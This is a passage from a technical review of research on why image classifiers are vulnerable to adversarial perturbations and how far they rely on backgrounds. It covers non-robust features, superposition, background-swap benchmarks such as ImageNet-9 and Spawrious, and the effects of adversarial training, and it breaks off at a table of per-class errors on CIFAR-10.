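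They then trained networks on these images with supervised learning and with three methods that don't use labels. Contrastive learning teaches a network to represent two altered copies of a picture alike, masked image modelling teaches it to fill in missing patches, and diffusion training teaches it to remove noise. For the three methods without labels, they then fitted a linear classifier to the network's internal representation. They report accuracy as a fraction of what the same method achieves with the original images.

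On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes, images with non-robust features reached 0.645 under supervised training but only 0.141 with a diffusion model and 0.074 with contrastive learning. Images with robust features reached 0.880, 0.861 and 0.775 under the same three methods. Li and colleagues also found that adversarial examples made for one kind of training rarely worked on models trained another way. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning.

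The networks that supplied the features were all supervised, which may have favoured supervised training. The result also does not contradict Ilyas and colleagues' findings on supervised networks, which did learn from the non-robust images. Nearly all the evidence on breed swaps comes from supervised classifiers, so these patterns could still explain it. But if the patterns were fine details of fur or grass, one might expect them to also help a network that learns to restore missing or noisy parts of pictures. They failed to, which suggests that they do not correspond closely to fur or grass.

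### Superposition

Another account places the weakness in how a network stores features. Each layer describes an image by a list of numbers, and a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists. A list of d numbers has room for only d directions at right angles to one another. Superposition is the storing of more features than that, so that some directions must overlap. If feature i has activation aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length 1, the network's reading of feature j is

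aⱼ + Σ (over i ≠ j) aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

The sum is interference from the other features. Most features are absent from ordinary photographs, so the sum stays small, but an attacker can make many small contributions add up. Suppose 400 features each overlap with a malamute feature by 0.1. Raising each by 0.025 adds 0.0025 per feature to the malamute reading, or 1.0 in total. The ℓ2 norm of that change is 0.5, and a change with the same norm to the malamute feature alone would add only 0.5.

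*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that small models became more vulnerable to attack as they stored more features per dimension, but leaves open how much this matters in practice. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tests the link in both directions. Its small models compressed 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstructed them. Making the features rarer in the data increased superposition, and vulnerability generally rose with it, except for a dip when features became stored in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In the paper's comparison, the ordinary models had about twice as much interference as the robust ones.

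The evidence from real networks is less direct because nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in them. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activity from a few features at a time, on ResNet-18 networks with different degrees of robustness. Reconstruction was better for more robust networks, as one would expect if they stored fewer overlapping features. Gorton and Lewis could think of no other cause, but another possible cause is that robust networks vary their activity along fewer directions, which would make it easier to rebuild whether or not the features overlapped less.

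Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, made the prediction more exact. In a linear network that compresses its input with a matrix E and then scores the classes with weight vectors w, the best ℓ2 perturbation for moving an image from class j to class k is proportional to

Eᵀ (w_k − w_j)

This is again the shortest route to a linear boundary. In the artificial task, each input value counted as evidence for one class, which made it possible to check whether a perturbation had changed the correct answer. PGD's perturbations were nearly parallel to the predicted ones, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the network had as many internal dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

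The same experiments suggest why attacks transfer between networks. When the input features were independent, networks trained from different starting points arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Correlations between pairs of features raised the rate to 33%, and correlations across all of them raised it to 98%. Gorton and Lewis suggest that interference could also explain the relabelling result, since the perturbations would contain mixtures of features that the network uses.

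### What superposition predicts about similar classes

Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the class scores, using four sets of photographs. They tested whether overlaps between the classes' weight vectors predicted how an attack would affect classes other than the original and the target. In one example, a perturbation that turned a truck into a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the one for "horse". On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten. The network with two dimensions was only 58.7% accurate, compared with 89.3% for the one with ten, so the account works best for networks that few people would use. Strong weight decay, a common method of keeping weights small, produced similar effects without a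 narrow layer.

Networks trained from different starting points developed similar overlaps, and the vectors for related classes, such as cat and dog, were close together. This helps to explain why an attack aimed at a distant class can end on a class close to the original. Suppose all weight vectors have length 1, the husky and malamute vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.8, and the teapot vector is at right angles to both. The scores start at 14.0 for husky, 13.1 for malamute and 0 for teapot. An attack adds a growing multiple of the teapot vector minus the husky vector to the internal representation. Each increase of 1 in that multiple lowers the husky score by 1 and the malamute score by 0.8, and raises the teapot score by 1. Malamute takes the lead when the multiple passes 4.5 and keeps it until about 7.3, when teapot overtakes it.

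An attack that stops in between therefore produces the label "malamute", even though it wasn't designed to. Many of the transfers that Ozbulak and colleagues counted may have stopped at an intermediate label like this.

However, the calculation needs only similar weight vectors, which classes can have without superposition. Stevinson and colleagues attribute the similarity to shared visual features, which could be parts of the animal, such as muzzles, or of the background, such as lawns. Superposition therefore describes how an attack can exploit the similarity between two classes, but the similarity comes from the training data.

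The prediction is less clear for individual features. In the artificial task, features that often occurred together were represented at right angles, which keeps them from interfering with each other. By that rule, snow and a husky's coat should interfere little, and an attack on the coat feature would work mainly through features that rarely appear with it. The perturbation might then consist largely of features unrelated to dogs or snow. But Stevinson and colleagues also cite work in which correlations caused related features to cluster, so it is unclear which arrangement a large image classifier would learn.

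Through interference, a small perturbation might change how strongly the network registers snow by activating many features that overlap with the snow feature. This also weakens one argument against the background explanation, that a small perturbation cannot reverse something as large as a snowfield.

### Starting from the dataset

All these methods begin with a trained network, but Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski (2026), in *Statistical Adversaries*, began with the data. They searched ImageNet for patterns strongly linked to particular labels, used statistical controls to discard chance correlations, and showed that the remaining signals changed models' predictions in predictable ways. The signals had more targeted effects than general damage to the image, and they worked across different network designs. Mandal and colleagues conclude that some vulnerabilities come from the dataset rather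 than the peculiarities of one model.

They compare the signals to backdoors, which are patterns that an attacker plants in training data so that a model gives a chosen label whenever they appear. Earlier work had found backdoors that nobody planted. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) gives the example of ImageNet's "tennis ball" class, which by its nature lets an attacker produce that label with a small change to the picture. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes patterns that were built from 100 images to work on three ImageNet networks and also worked on others. It names the dataset as an important root cause and suggests that the networks may learn similar low-level spurious features from it.

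These results make it more plausible that an attack can exploit accidental regularities in ImageNet, including those in the scenery. But a pattern strongly correlated with a label can also be part of the object, like the markings on a husky's face.

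## Audits of datasets and swaps of backgrounds

Searching for patterns that predict ImageNet's labels does not show whether a pattern belongs to an object, such as a dog, or to its background. To find out, researchers have asked people to inspect what a network responds to, erased objects from photographs, and pasted objects into new scenes.

### Sorting a network's features by hand

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) had crowd workers judge whether features of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. Singla and Feizi chose a network trained this way because its features more often correspond to something a person can recognise. For each class, they multiplied the average activation of each of the 2,048 units in the last hidden layer by its weight in the class score, and kept the five units with the largest products.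 Workers judged each unit from the images that activated it most strongly, with heatmaps over the relevant pixels.

The study covered 232 classes, a mix of the easiest and hardest for several models. A majority of workers judged 160 of the 1,160 units (14%) spurious, and 93 classes had at least one such unit. The share may differ for classes of medium difficulty.

Singla and Feizi then added noise to the pixels under the heatmaps. If a network relied mainly on the object, noise over core features should reduce its accuracy much more than noise over spurious ones. They found no significant difference on four standard networks. For the class "drake", a standard ResNet-50's accuracy fell by more than 40% when they corrupted any one of the spurious features, and by less than 5% when they corrupted a core feature.

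Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, screened all 1,000 classes and set a higher bar. They call a spurious feature harmful only if it triggers the class on its own, with no such object in the picture. Their method splits the logit of class k into separate contributions:

f_k(x) = Σₗ αₗ(x) + constant

Each component αₗ measures one way the training images of the class differ. Among hummingbird images, one component tracks the bird feeder, which is visible in 15% of them. One person inspected ten components per class, taking about 45 seconds a class, and a second person checked the results. The two-person review identified 322 spurious features in 233 classes. When Neuhaus and colleagues collected web photographs of feeders without birds, four ImageNet networks labelled them "hummingbird".

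This standard is too strict for cues that might separate two breeds. A classifier may well give a snowfield without a dog a label such as "alp" or "dogsled", and snow would then not count as harmful for the husky class. In a photograph of a sled dog, the same snow could still determine whether the classifier chooses husky or malamute.

Neuhaus and colleagues also describe features that two classes share unequally. Both fireboats and fountains appear with jets of water, and a network associates the jet with whichever class has more such training images. If, as in the earlier example, 60% of husky photographs and 20% of malamute photographs contain snow, the network would mistake malamutes for huskies more often in snow, and huskies for malamutes less often. A simple test for such a cue would be to compare how often each breed is mistaken for the other in photographs with and without snow,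 although differences between the animals could also produce a lopsided result.

### Photographs without the dog

A more direct method is to erase the object and run a network on what remains. *Corner Cases* (Fatima, Jung and Keuper, 2025) did this for ImageNet's validation images, using one model to outline the object and another to fill the hole with plausible scenery. It then measured the accuracy of a ConvNeXt network on each class. High accuracy means the network can recognise the class from its surroundings. Accuracy was high for snorkels, bobsleds, volleyballs and geysers.

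At the other end, Fatima and colleagues picked ten classes that the network could hardly recognise from the background alone. Nine are dog breeds, including the Chihuahua, the basset and the Rhodesian ridgeback, and the tenth is the box turtle.

That is evidence against a strong link between each breed and its own kind of place, but the test is coarse. A lawn may raise the scores of all dog breeds equally, in which case the network would still fail to name the breed. None of the nine breeds is a sled dog, so the result doesn't establish whether the network associates huskies with snow. A background cue can also be too weak to produce the label "husky" from an empty landscape but strong enough to decide between "husky" and "malamute" when their scores are close. One could measure this by recording how often the empty scene gives "husky" a higher score than "malamute", whichever label ranks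 first overall.

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, also examined the wrong answers. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet scenes and checked each scene by eye, because automatic erasure often left parts of the object behind. Six representative networks still gave the missing object's label 13.3% of the time on average, against 0.1% by chance. About a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 classes most similar to the true one. Across all 35 models in the study, such answers were 8.9 times as frequent as in a shuffled comparison.

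Scenery can therefore lead a network to a related class even when no object is present. The background explanation needs this pattern to explain why one dog class is mistaken for another, although the averages cover all kinds of objects, not dogs alone. Bersch and colleagues also measured similarity by the class weight vectors of ten classifiers, and shared scenery can make these vectors more alike, just as shared anatomy can.

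### ImageNet-9 and the background gap

*Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known set of images for separating objects from backgrounds. Its base dataset, ImageNet-9, merges 370 ImageNet classes into nine: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Each of the nine has 5,045 training images and 450 test images. The paper also introduced seven altered versions of these images. Some keep only the background, with the object's area blacked out or covered with a repeated strip of the background. Others cut out the object and paste it onto a different background.

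Networks trained on the background-only images reached about 40–50% accuracy, both on other background-only images and on ordinary photographs, compared with 11% for guessing. Part of this accuracy may come from the shape of the hole where the object was, since the hole's size indicates the object's size. A network trained only on objects against black still scored about 23% on background-only images, apparently by using such clues.

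The background gap is the difference in a network's accuracy between two sets of images with pasted objects. In one, each object gets a background from another image of its own class. In the other, the background comes from a random class. Both sets contain ragged edges and other traces of cutting and pasting, so the effects of these traces largely cancel. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 82.3% with backgrounds from the right class and 76.3% with random ones, a gap of 6.0 points. The same architecture trained on the nine broad classes scored 89.9% and 75.6%, a gap of 14.3 points. Across all the networks tested, the gap was 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points after training on the nine classes.

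Xiao and colleagues also searched for the worst background for each object, and for 87.5% of the objects they found at least one that made the classifier return the background's class. This figure is the success rate of an attacker who can try a large collection of backgrounds on each object and keep whichever works, though people often quote it as if backgrounds usually overruled objects. With random backgrounds, networks of the same kind were right about three-quarters of the time. The most effective insect background made the classifier label 52% of the other objects as insects, but most insect backgrounds did so far less often.

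The dog class merges 116 breeds, so, as with Restricted ImageNet, the results cannot include a single breed swap.

An experiment by Xiao and colleagues comes closer. They suspected that networks trained on finer classes would rely less on backgrounds, because members of a broad class often share scenery and a network must use the object itself to tell them apart. They took 16 original classes from each broad class and trained networks on divisions ranging from 9 merged classes to all 144. The background gap was 13.3 points for the finest division, only 2.3 points less than for the coarsest. Training on fine distinctions therefore did little to make a network ignore scenery when it separated broad classes such as dogs and fish. The experiment did not put one breed against another breed's usual background, which is the swap most relevant to confusion between similar classes.

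More accurate networks were better at recognising classes from backgrounds alone, but they also lost less accuracy when the background was wrong. Both can be true because a network can learn more about backgrounds and still rely more on the object when the two conflict. Adversarial training did not eliminate the loss of accuracy from wrong backgrounds, whereas training on randomly swapped backgrounds nearly did.

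### Four breeds in the wrong places

*Spawrious* treats breeds as separate classes. Lynch and colleagues generated its 152,064 images with Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from text. Every prompt named a breed and one of six settings: beach, desert, dirt, jungle, mountain or snow. Prompts could also specify black, brown or white fur, a pose and a time of day. These options were the same for all breeds, so fur colour should correlate only weakly with the label. A second program captioned each picture, and Lynch and colleagues discarded pictures whose captions lacked keywords such as "dog".

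In the hard one-to-one version, most training images show a breed against its own background, and the few others show it on a beach, a background all four breeds share. In the test images, each breed appears against another breed's main background.

| Breed | Main background in training | Background in the test | Breed usually seen there in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | Jungle | Mountain | Dachshund |
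| Dachshund | Mountain | Snow | Labrador |
| Labrador | Snow | Desert | Corgi |
| Corgi | Desert | Jungle | Bulldog |

Networks were 98–99% accurate when the test images had the same backgrounds as in training. After the rotation, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 with standard training fell to 71.3%. Its pretraining on ImageNet, which includes many dog breeds, probably helped.

The network's errors follow the background. Lynch and colleagues show a bulldog on a mountain that the network called a dachshund, the breed it had seen on mountains in training. The test places dachshunds in snow, and the network most often mistook them for Labradors, the breed it had seen in snow. This was also the largest error in the table of true and predicted breeds. A short-legged dachshund does not look much like a Labrador, so resemblance is a poor explanation for the error.

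The animal nevertheless mattered more than the scene. In training, jungle backgrounds appeared only with bulldogs, while the test contains no bulldogs in the jungle. A classifier that relied on the background alone would therefore mislabel every jungle image in the test as a bulldog. The same holds for the other three settings, so it would score zero overall. An accuracy of 71.3% means that the dog's own features outweighed the background in most pictures, even though the background predicted the breed almost perfectly in training.

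In the hard many-to-many version, the training images show bulldogs and dachshunds on beaches and in snow, and Labradors and corgis on mountains and in deserts. The test images swap the two pairs of settings, and the ResNet-50 scored 58.7% on them. Because two breeds share each setting, a misleading background should push the model towards labelling a bulldog as a Labrador or a corgi, without determining which.

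The published example for this version shows a bulldog in snow that the network classified as a Labrador. According to the caption, Labradors were paired with snow in training, but the list of training backgrounds pairs snow with bulldogs and dachshunds. Either the example or the list is wrong, so the one-to-one results are better evidence that the network's errors depend on the background.

The scores also depend heavily on which breeds are paired with which backgrounds. The same ResNet-50 scored 83.8%, 53.1% and 58.7% on the three many-to-many versions. The "medium" version was therefore harder than the "hard" one for this network, whereas the reverse was true for a smaller ResNet-18. Lynch and colleagues chose the combinations by how badly a standard network did on them, and they offer no theory of why some are harder. The scores measure how far backgrounds can mislead a network under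 severe conditions, but not how often this happens to networks trained on real photographs, where no breed is confined to its own setting.

### The husky and the wolf

The most famous example of a background error is a classifier that distinguished huskies from wolves by detecting snow. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) built this bad classifier on purpose for *Why Should I Trust You?*, although the story is usually told as if researchers discovered the flaw in a network that had worked well.

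"Why Should I Trust You?" (Ribeiro et al., 2016) trained a logistic regression classifier, a simple linear model, on 20 images picked by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other images, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light area at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal's colour or pose.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested how people judge a classifier by showing them ten of its predictions, including a husky in snow labelled "wolf" and a wolf without snow labelled "husky". More than a third of the participants said they trusted the classifier, and a little under half mentioned snow as something it might be using. Their trust dropped sharply after they saw which parts of each picture had influenced the prediction.

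The example shows that a classifier can learn to recognize snow instead of the animal when snow correlates perfectly with the label, which is unsurprising with only 20 training images. It is not evidence that ImageNet networks use snow to separate huskies from wolves or malamutes, and it involves no adversarial perturbation. Snow in this training set also indicated that the animal was *not* a husky, contrary to the usual assumption about sled dogs.

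### Newer tests of scene and size

Bersch and colleagues varied the mismatch between object and background by degrees, whereas most background swaps compare a suitable scene with an unsuitable one. They pasted objects into scenes taken from other classes and ranked each pairing by the distance between the two classes' weight vectors. In all 35 models, accuracy declined steadily as the distance grew, falling by about 9 to 19 points between the closest and the most distant pairings. The decline remained after they allowed for the object's size and position and for differences between individual objects and backgrounds.

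This trend bears on breed swaps, because a malamute's usual scene is close to a husky's on such a scale. Accuracy was highest for the closest pairings, where it should have dipped if the backgrounds of similar classes were especially good at triggering wrong labels. This is probably because a similar class's scene resembles the object's own and still supports the right kind of answer. But accuracy counts all errors together, so the published trend doesn't show whether close pairings, while causing fewer errors overall, could still cause more swaps between similar classes.

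Nature scenes mostly produced the expected decline in accuracy for distant objects, but scenes with traces of people, such as rooms and streets, more often produced an increase. Bersch and colleagues suggest that nature scenes look more uniform and so create stronger expectations. If so, a dog photographed in snow or on grass may be more exposed to background effects than one on a sofa.

They also examined how one vision transformer reached its wrong answers. In some errors, many patches of the image indicated the correct object, but the model predicted another class. The correct class was then almost always among the top five, typically in second place. A misleading background can therefore move the correct class down one place, much as the smallest adversarial perturbations do, though this similarity doesn't prove that the causes are similar.

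Changing the background reduces accuracy more when the object is small. Fatima and colleagues pasted objects at several sizes onto either their original background, with the object erased, or a random one. When the object filled a quarter of the picture, a ResNet-50 scored 65.9% on original backgrounds and 46.6% on random ones. When it filled a sixteenth, the scores were 38.6% and 8.7%. ImageNet objects fill about half the picture on average, so these tests exaggerate how much the background affects the classification of a typical photograph.

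A second version of their test places nine dog breeds and the box turtle on backgrounds that networks associate strongly with other things, such as bobsleds and volleyballs. Networks did much worse on these images than on ones with random backgrounds. A sufficiently suggestive background can therefore mislead a network even about breeds it normally recognises by the animal itself. The wrong labels in such a test should tend to be things associated with the background, as in Fatima and colleagues' example of a tench that was labelled a zucchini. Adversarial attacks on canines, by contrast, mostly produce the labels of other canines.

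### CLIP and other multimodal models

CLIP showed the same decline with distance in the tests by Bersch and colleagues, although learning from captions instead of a fixed list of classes might have made it less dependent on ImageNet's usual backgrounds. When shown only backgrounds, however, it had the correct class among its top five answers less often than some other recent designs did. In the tests by Fatima and colleagues, a vision transformer pretrained with CLIP and then trained on ImageNet's labels was no more resistant to background changes. For objects filling a quarter of the picture, it scored 71.3% on original backgrounds and 46.4% on random ones, a larger difference than for the ResNet-50.

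Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, searched CLIP for such dependences automatically. They ran an object detector over the photographs of a class and, for each thing s that it found, calculated

accuracy when s is present − accuracy when s is absent

CLIP recognised ImageNet's baby pacifiers less accurately when there was no baby in the picture. But it had not learned a link between gender and hair colour that networks trained on labels often learn from a popular portrait dataset. A correlation that affects one kind of model need not affect another, so results from ImageNet classifiers do not necessarily apply to multimodal models.

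The same calculation could compare huskies with and without snow. The result would be only a first indication, because photographs in snow may differ in other ways, such as how large the dog appears. Yang and colleagues also point out that a drop in accuracy when a cue is missing does not make the cue spurious. A model may fail on taxis that are not yellow, but someone still has to decide whether yellow is part of being a taxi. CLIP dates from 2021, and these findings are weak evidence about the much larger multimodal assistants of 2026, which have seen far more images and can describe an animal before naming it.

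### Cues that spread inside the network

*Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026) follows background cues through the layers of a network. It uses Waterbirds, in which water birds mostly appear over water and land birds over land, and UrbanCars, which links types of car to their surroundings. Standard networks averaged 96.8% accuracy on Waterbirds but reached only 75.8% on the worst combination of bird and background. On UrbanCars, the figures were 94.7% and 47.7%.

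Wang and Lu ran each network on a picture and on a matched copy without the cue. At a chosen layer, they took the internal activity at the cue's location and replaced it with the activity from the copy. They then measured how much of the cue's effect this removed:

W = (z − z_replaced) / (z − z_without)

where z is the logit of the predicted class for the original picture, z_without is its logit for the copy, and z_replaced is its logit after the replacement. If the logit is 10 with the cue and 7 without it, and the replacement lowers it to 7.3, then W is 0.9. If the replacement lowers it only to 9.7, W is 0.1.

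Replacing the activity early in the network removed most of the effect. Replacing it later did not, because information about the cue had spread to other locations. This happened in 86–93% of cases, typically a little past the middle of the network. According to the paper's subtitle, classifiers keep using cues "after they are removed", but this is true only when the removal happens late, inside the network. Removing the cue from the photograph itself removes its effect by definition, because W uses that result as its baseline.

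The finding matters for audits that rely on heatmaps because, late in a network, activity at the dog's location may already contain information about the surrounding snow. A heatmap that covers the dog is therefore weaker evidence of an object feature than it appears, and crowd workers who judge features by heatmaps could miss some background cues.

### Disagreement between benchmarks

Researchers use many of these image sets to rank training methods by how well they prevent reliance on spurious features. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found that the rankings often disagree, which suggests that the sets don't all measure the same thing. The best method on Waterbirds was the second-worst on NICO++, another image set that shows objects in varied contexts.

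Bell and colleagues proposed three requirements. A standard network should do clearly worse on some groups of images than on others, different methods should get different scores, and a benchmark should agree most with others that pose a similar difficulty. To measure that difficulty, they trained one network normally and another with extra weight on rare groups, such as water birds over land. They then calculated

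K = log [ P(correct labels | reweighted network) / P(correct labels | standard network) ]

for the group with the worst results. A high K means that the spurious correlation is a large part of what makes the task hard. K was 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.01 for the ImageNet-9 benchmark.

ImageNet-9 failed all three requirements. A standard network's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.65 points across groups, against 12.65 for Waterbirds, and the methods' scores were also close together. This makes ImageNet-9 a poor dataset for choosing a training method, but the background gap is still real, because Xiao and colleagues measured it by changing the background of the same objects.

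Because the benchmarks disagree, a score on any one of them is not a reliable measure of a network's general dependence on backgrounds. Benchmarks can differ in how strong the correlation is, how hard the objects are to tell apart, and how obvious the scenery is. Bell and colleagues did not test *Spawrious*, but its scores vary by 30 points between versions with the same structure, which suggests that it has the same problem. For the husky and the malamute, the most informative benchmark would use those two breeds and the backgrounds they have in the training data.

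### A new scene is a large change

These experiments establish that a background can change the breed a network predicts, at least when training ties breeds to places. In every case the scene changes visibly. Suppose that the background fills half of a 224 by 224 colour photograph, and that a new scene typically changes its pixel values by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. That change has an ℓ2 norm of about 82. DeepFool changed GoogLeNet's answer with a perturbation of roughly 0.4, about 200 times smaller. Even the generous ℓ∞ budget of 38/255 in the transfer counts would rule out such a swap, since it limits the change in each pixel value to about 0.15.

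A classifier's sensitivity to a new scene does not show what a small perturbation alters. In the earlier snow example, changing the scene alone could change the prediction from husky to malamute, yet the smallest ℓ2 perturbation of the snowy photograph mainly altered the dog's markings.

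## Retraining experiments: changing the correlation or the training method

Retraining tests cause more directly than inspecting a finished network, which has already combined what it learned from animals with what it learned from scenery. Researchers train the same architecture several times and change only one thing, either a correlation in the training images or the training method. If the resulting networks differ more than networks from repeated runs of the same training do, the change is responsible.

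Waterbirds suits this kind of test because its makers pasted birds onto photographs of land or water, so researchers can set the correlation themselves. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a ResNet-50 on versions in which the background matched the type of bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of images. Accuracy on each network's worst combination of bird and background was 91.9%, 73.8% and 38.4% respectively. The comparison shows that the correlation caused the third network to do badly on unusual backgrounds. An audit of that network alone could have found the poor performance but not its cause.

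Changing the training method is a less precise test than changing the correlation. Adversarial training, which trains a network on images perturbed by an attack, changes the network's accuracy and features as well as its robustness, so a difference between two networks can have several causes.

### Why adversarial training can increase reliance on scenery

*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) found that training a network to resist attacks often makes it depend more on backgrounds. The opposite would follow from the common view that networks are vulnerable to attack because they rely on spurious features that an attacker can manipulate.

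They start with a linear model that predicts a number Y from a list of features X, using weights θ. Only the core features affect Y. The spurious features correlate with the core ones but add no information. An attacker with budget ε in the ℓp norm can increase the size of the prediction error by ε‖θ‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, so q is 2 for an ℓ2 attack and 1 for an ℓ∞ attack. If the features and the noise follow normal distributions, the average squared error under attack is

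(1 − 2/π) σ² + ( √(2/π) σ + ε‖θ‖_q )²

where σ² is the average squared error without an attack. Standard training minimises only σ², which is lowest when all the weight is on core features. Adversarial training must also keep the norm of the weights small, and spurious features can help with that.

Suppose a spurious feature exactly copies the one core feature. A weight of 1 on the core feature then predicts Y as well as a weight of 0.5 on each. An ℓ2 attack of size ε can shift the prediction by ε if all the weight is on the core feature, but by only about 0.71ε if the weight is split, so splitting is better. An ℓ∞ attack can shift the prediction by ε in both cases, because it can change both features by the full ε at once. If the copy were imperfect, using it would add some ordinary error, which might be worth accepting under ℓ2 but not under ℓ∞, where splitting the weight has no benefit.

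The result for ℓ∞ changes if the spurious feature has larger values. If they are three times as large, a weight of 1/3 on that feature alone gives the same prediction and reduces the penalty to ε × 0.33, because the attacker's budget is now small relative to the feature.

Moayeri and colleagues found this pattern in a model with two core features and three spurious ones. As the budget grew, ℓ1 and ℓ2 adversarial training put more of the squared weight on the spurious features. ℓ∞ training did so only after the researchers scaled those features up. When they broke the correlation at test time, performance always dropped more for a model that used all the features than for one restricted to the core features.

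In a photograph, a feature's scale corresponds to how much the pixels must change to reverse it. Turning a snowfield into a lawn takes large changes, so by this reasoning even an ℓ∞-trained network could come to rely on snow. But the usual backgrounds of huskies and malamutes may differ only slightly. Moayeri and colleagues make a similar conjecture about ImageNet. They suggest that a smaller perturbation can make a background fit some wrong class when there are 1,000 classes than when there are ten with very different backgrounds. If so, ℓ∞ training should increase reliance on backgrounds less when a network distinguishes breeds than when it distinguishes broad categories.

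The model assumes that core and spurious features are separate parts of the input, which is more realistic when the spurious feature is an animal's background than when it is the colour cast of the whole picture. It also assumes unlimited training data.

### Twenty adversarially trained networks

Moayeri and colleagues tested the prediction on twenty networks that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet. Ten were ResNet-18s and ten were ResNet-50s. For each architecture, five networks were trained with ℓ2 budgets (0.25 to 5) and five with ℓ∞ budgets (0.5/255 to 8/255), each with a different budget. They compared each network with a standard one of the same architecture.

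The main measure was the background gap on ImageNet-9. Nine of the ten ℓ2 networks had a larger gap than the standard network, as did five of the ten ℓ∞ networks. The ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy when random backgrounds replaced backgrounds from the right class, compared with 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50.

On Waterbirds, they kept each network's features fixed and trained only a new final layer, using images in which 95% of the backgrounds matched the bird. The accuracy gap between matching and mismatching backgrounds was larger than the standard network's in all ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks. In both tests, the gap mostly grew with the training budget.

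Lower overall accuracy could explain part of these results, but it cannot by itself explain the difference between the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ networks, which the linear model predicts. The ResNet-50 trained with the largest ℓ2 budget scored only 56.1% on ordinary ImageNet images, against 75.8% for the standard one, and Xiao and colleagues had found that less accurate networks lose more accuracy on wrong backgrounds anyway. But the ℓ∞ networks had lost similar amounts of overall accuracy (the one with the largest budget scored 54.5%) and showed the effect much less consistently.

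Two further comparisons also suggest that adversarial training makes networks rely more on backgrounds. Adversarially trained networks lost more accuracy than expected on ObjectNet, a set of household objects photographed in unusual positions and settings, but not on images with added noise or blur, which damage object and background alike. ObjectNet also varies the viewing angle, so backgrounds may not explain all of the extra loss. Moayeri and colleagues added noise either to the object or to the rest of the picture. ℓ2 training made networks less sensitive to the object relative to the background in two datasets. ℓ∞ training did so in a dataset with ten broad classes, but not consistently in one with all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

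In later tests on a wider version of ResNet-50, however, some ℓ∞ networks had smaller background gaps than the standard network. The linear model explains why ℓ∞ training might leave reliance on the background unchanged, but not why it would reduce that reliance.

These results count against the idea that attacks on standard networks mainly exploit broad scenery such as snow or grass. If they did, networks trained to resist attacks should rely less on such scenery. The results leave open whether attacks exploit faint background textures. Adversarial training could make a network rely less on the texture of snow but more on the large white area, and the background gap does not separate these effects.

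### A colour cue that made attacks harder

To test the effect of a spurious correlation, Moayeri and colleagues added one to CIFAR-10. They tinted each image red or green by adding 0.25 to every value in that colour channel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Most images in classes 0–4 were red and most in classes 5–9 were green. They varied the ratio of images with their group's main tint to images with the opposite one from 1:1, where the tint carries no information about the class, to 19:1, where it matches the class group 95% of the time. For each ratio, they trained a ResNet-18 with standard training and then attacked it on test images with the same correlation.

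The network's accuracy increased with the strength of the correlation. The accuracy gap between the strongest and weakest correlations was up to four times as large under attack as on unaltered images. A cue based on brightness instead of colour had a similar effect.

The size of the cue helps explain this. To turn a red tint into a green one, an attacker would have to lower every red value and raise every green value by 0.25, or about 64/255, which is eight times the limit of 8/255 that researchers commonly use on CIFAR-10. Smaller changes may still be able to disrupt a network's response to tint, but the accuracy figures suggest that these attacks did not fully do so.

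The same happened with real backgrounds. Moayeri and colleagues fine-tuned some networks on ImageNet-9 images with backgrounds from the right class and others on images with random backgrounds, then tested each network on the kind of images it was fine-tuned on. Backgrounds from the right class improved accuracy for every network, and the improvement was nearly always larger under attack.

Both experiments support the point from the earlier snow example that a network can rely heavily on a spurious cue and be harder to attack because of it, as long as the cue is present and points to the right class.

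The tint also happens to separate cats (class 3, usually red) from dogs (class 5, usually green), a pair that networks often confuse. It may therefore have made cats harder to turn into dogs, and attacked cats may more often have become birds or deer, which are also usually red. The few green cats, however, should be easier than usual to turn into dogs. The published accuracies cover all ten classes together, so they do not confirm either effect.

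A tint shared by birds and deer does not help a model tell them apart. Likewise, snow would protect huskies from being misclassified as malamutes only if it were more common with huskies than with malamutes.

### Which classes remain confused after adversarial training

Adversarial training helps some classes more than others. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared standard and adversarially trained versions of a small ResNet on CIFAR-10. Under an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 8/255, the standard network misclassified every image, so differences in robustness between classes could be seen only in the adversarially trained network.

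| Class | Error on unaltered images, standard training | Error on unaltered images, adversarial training | Error under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

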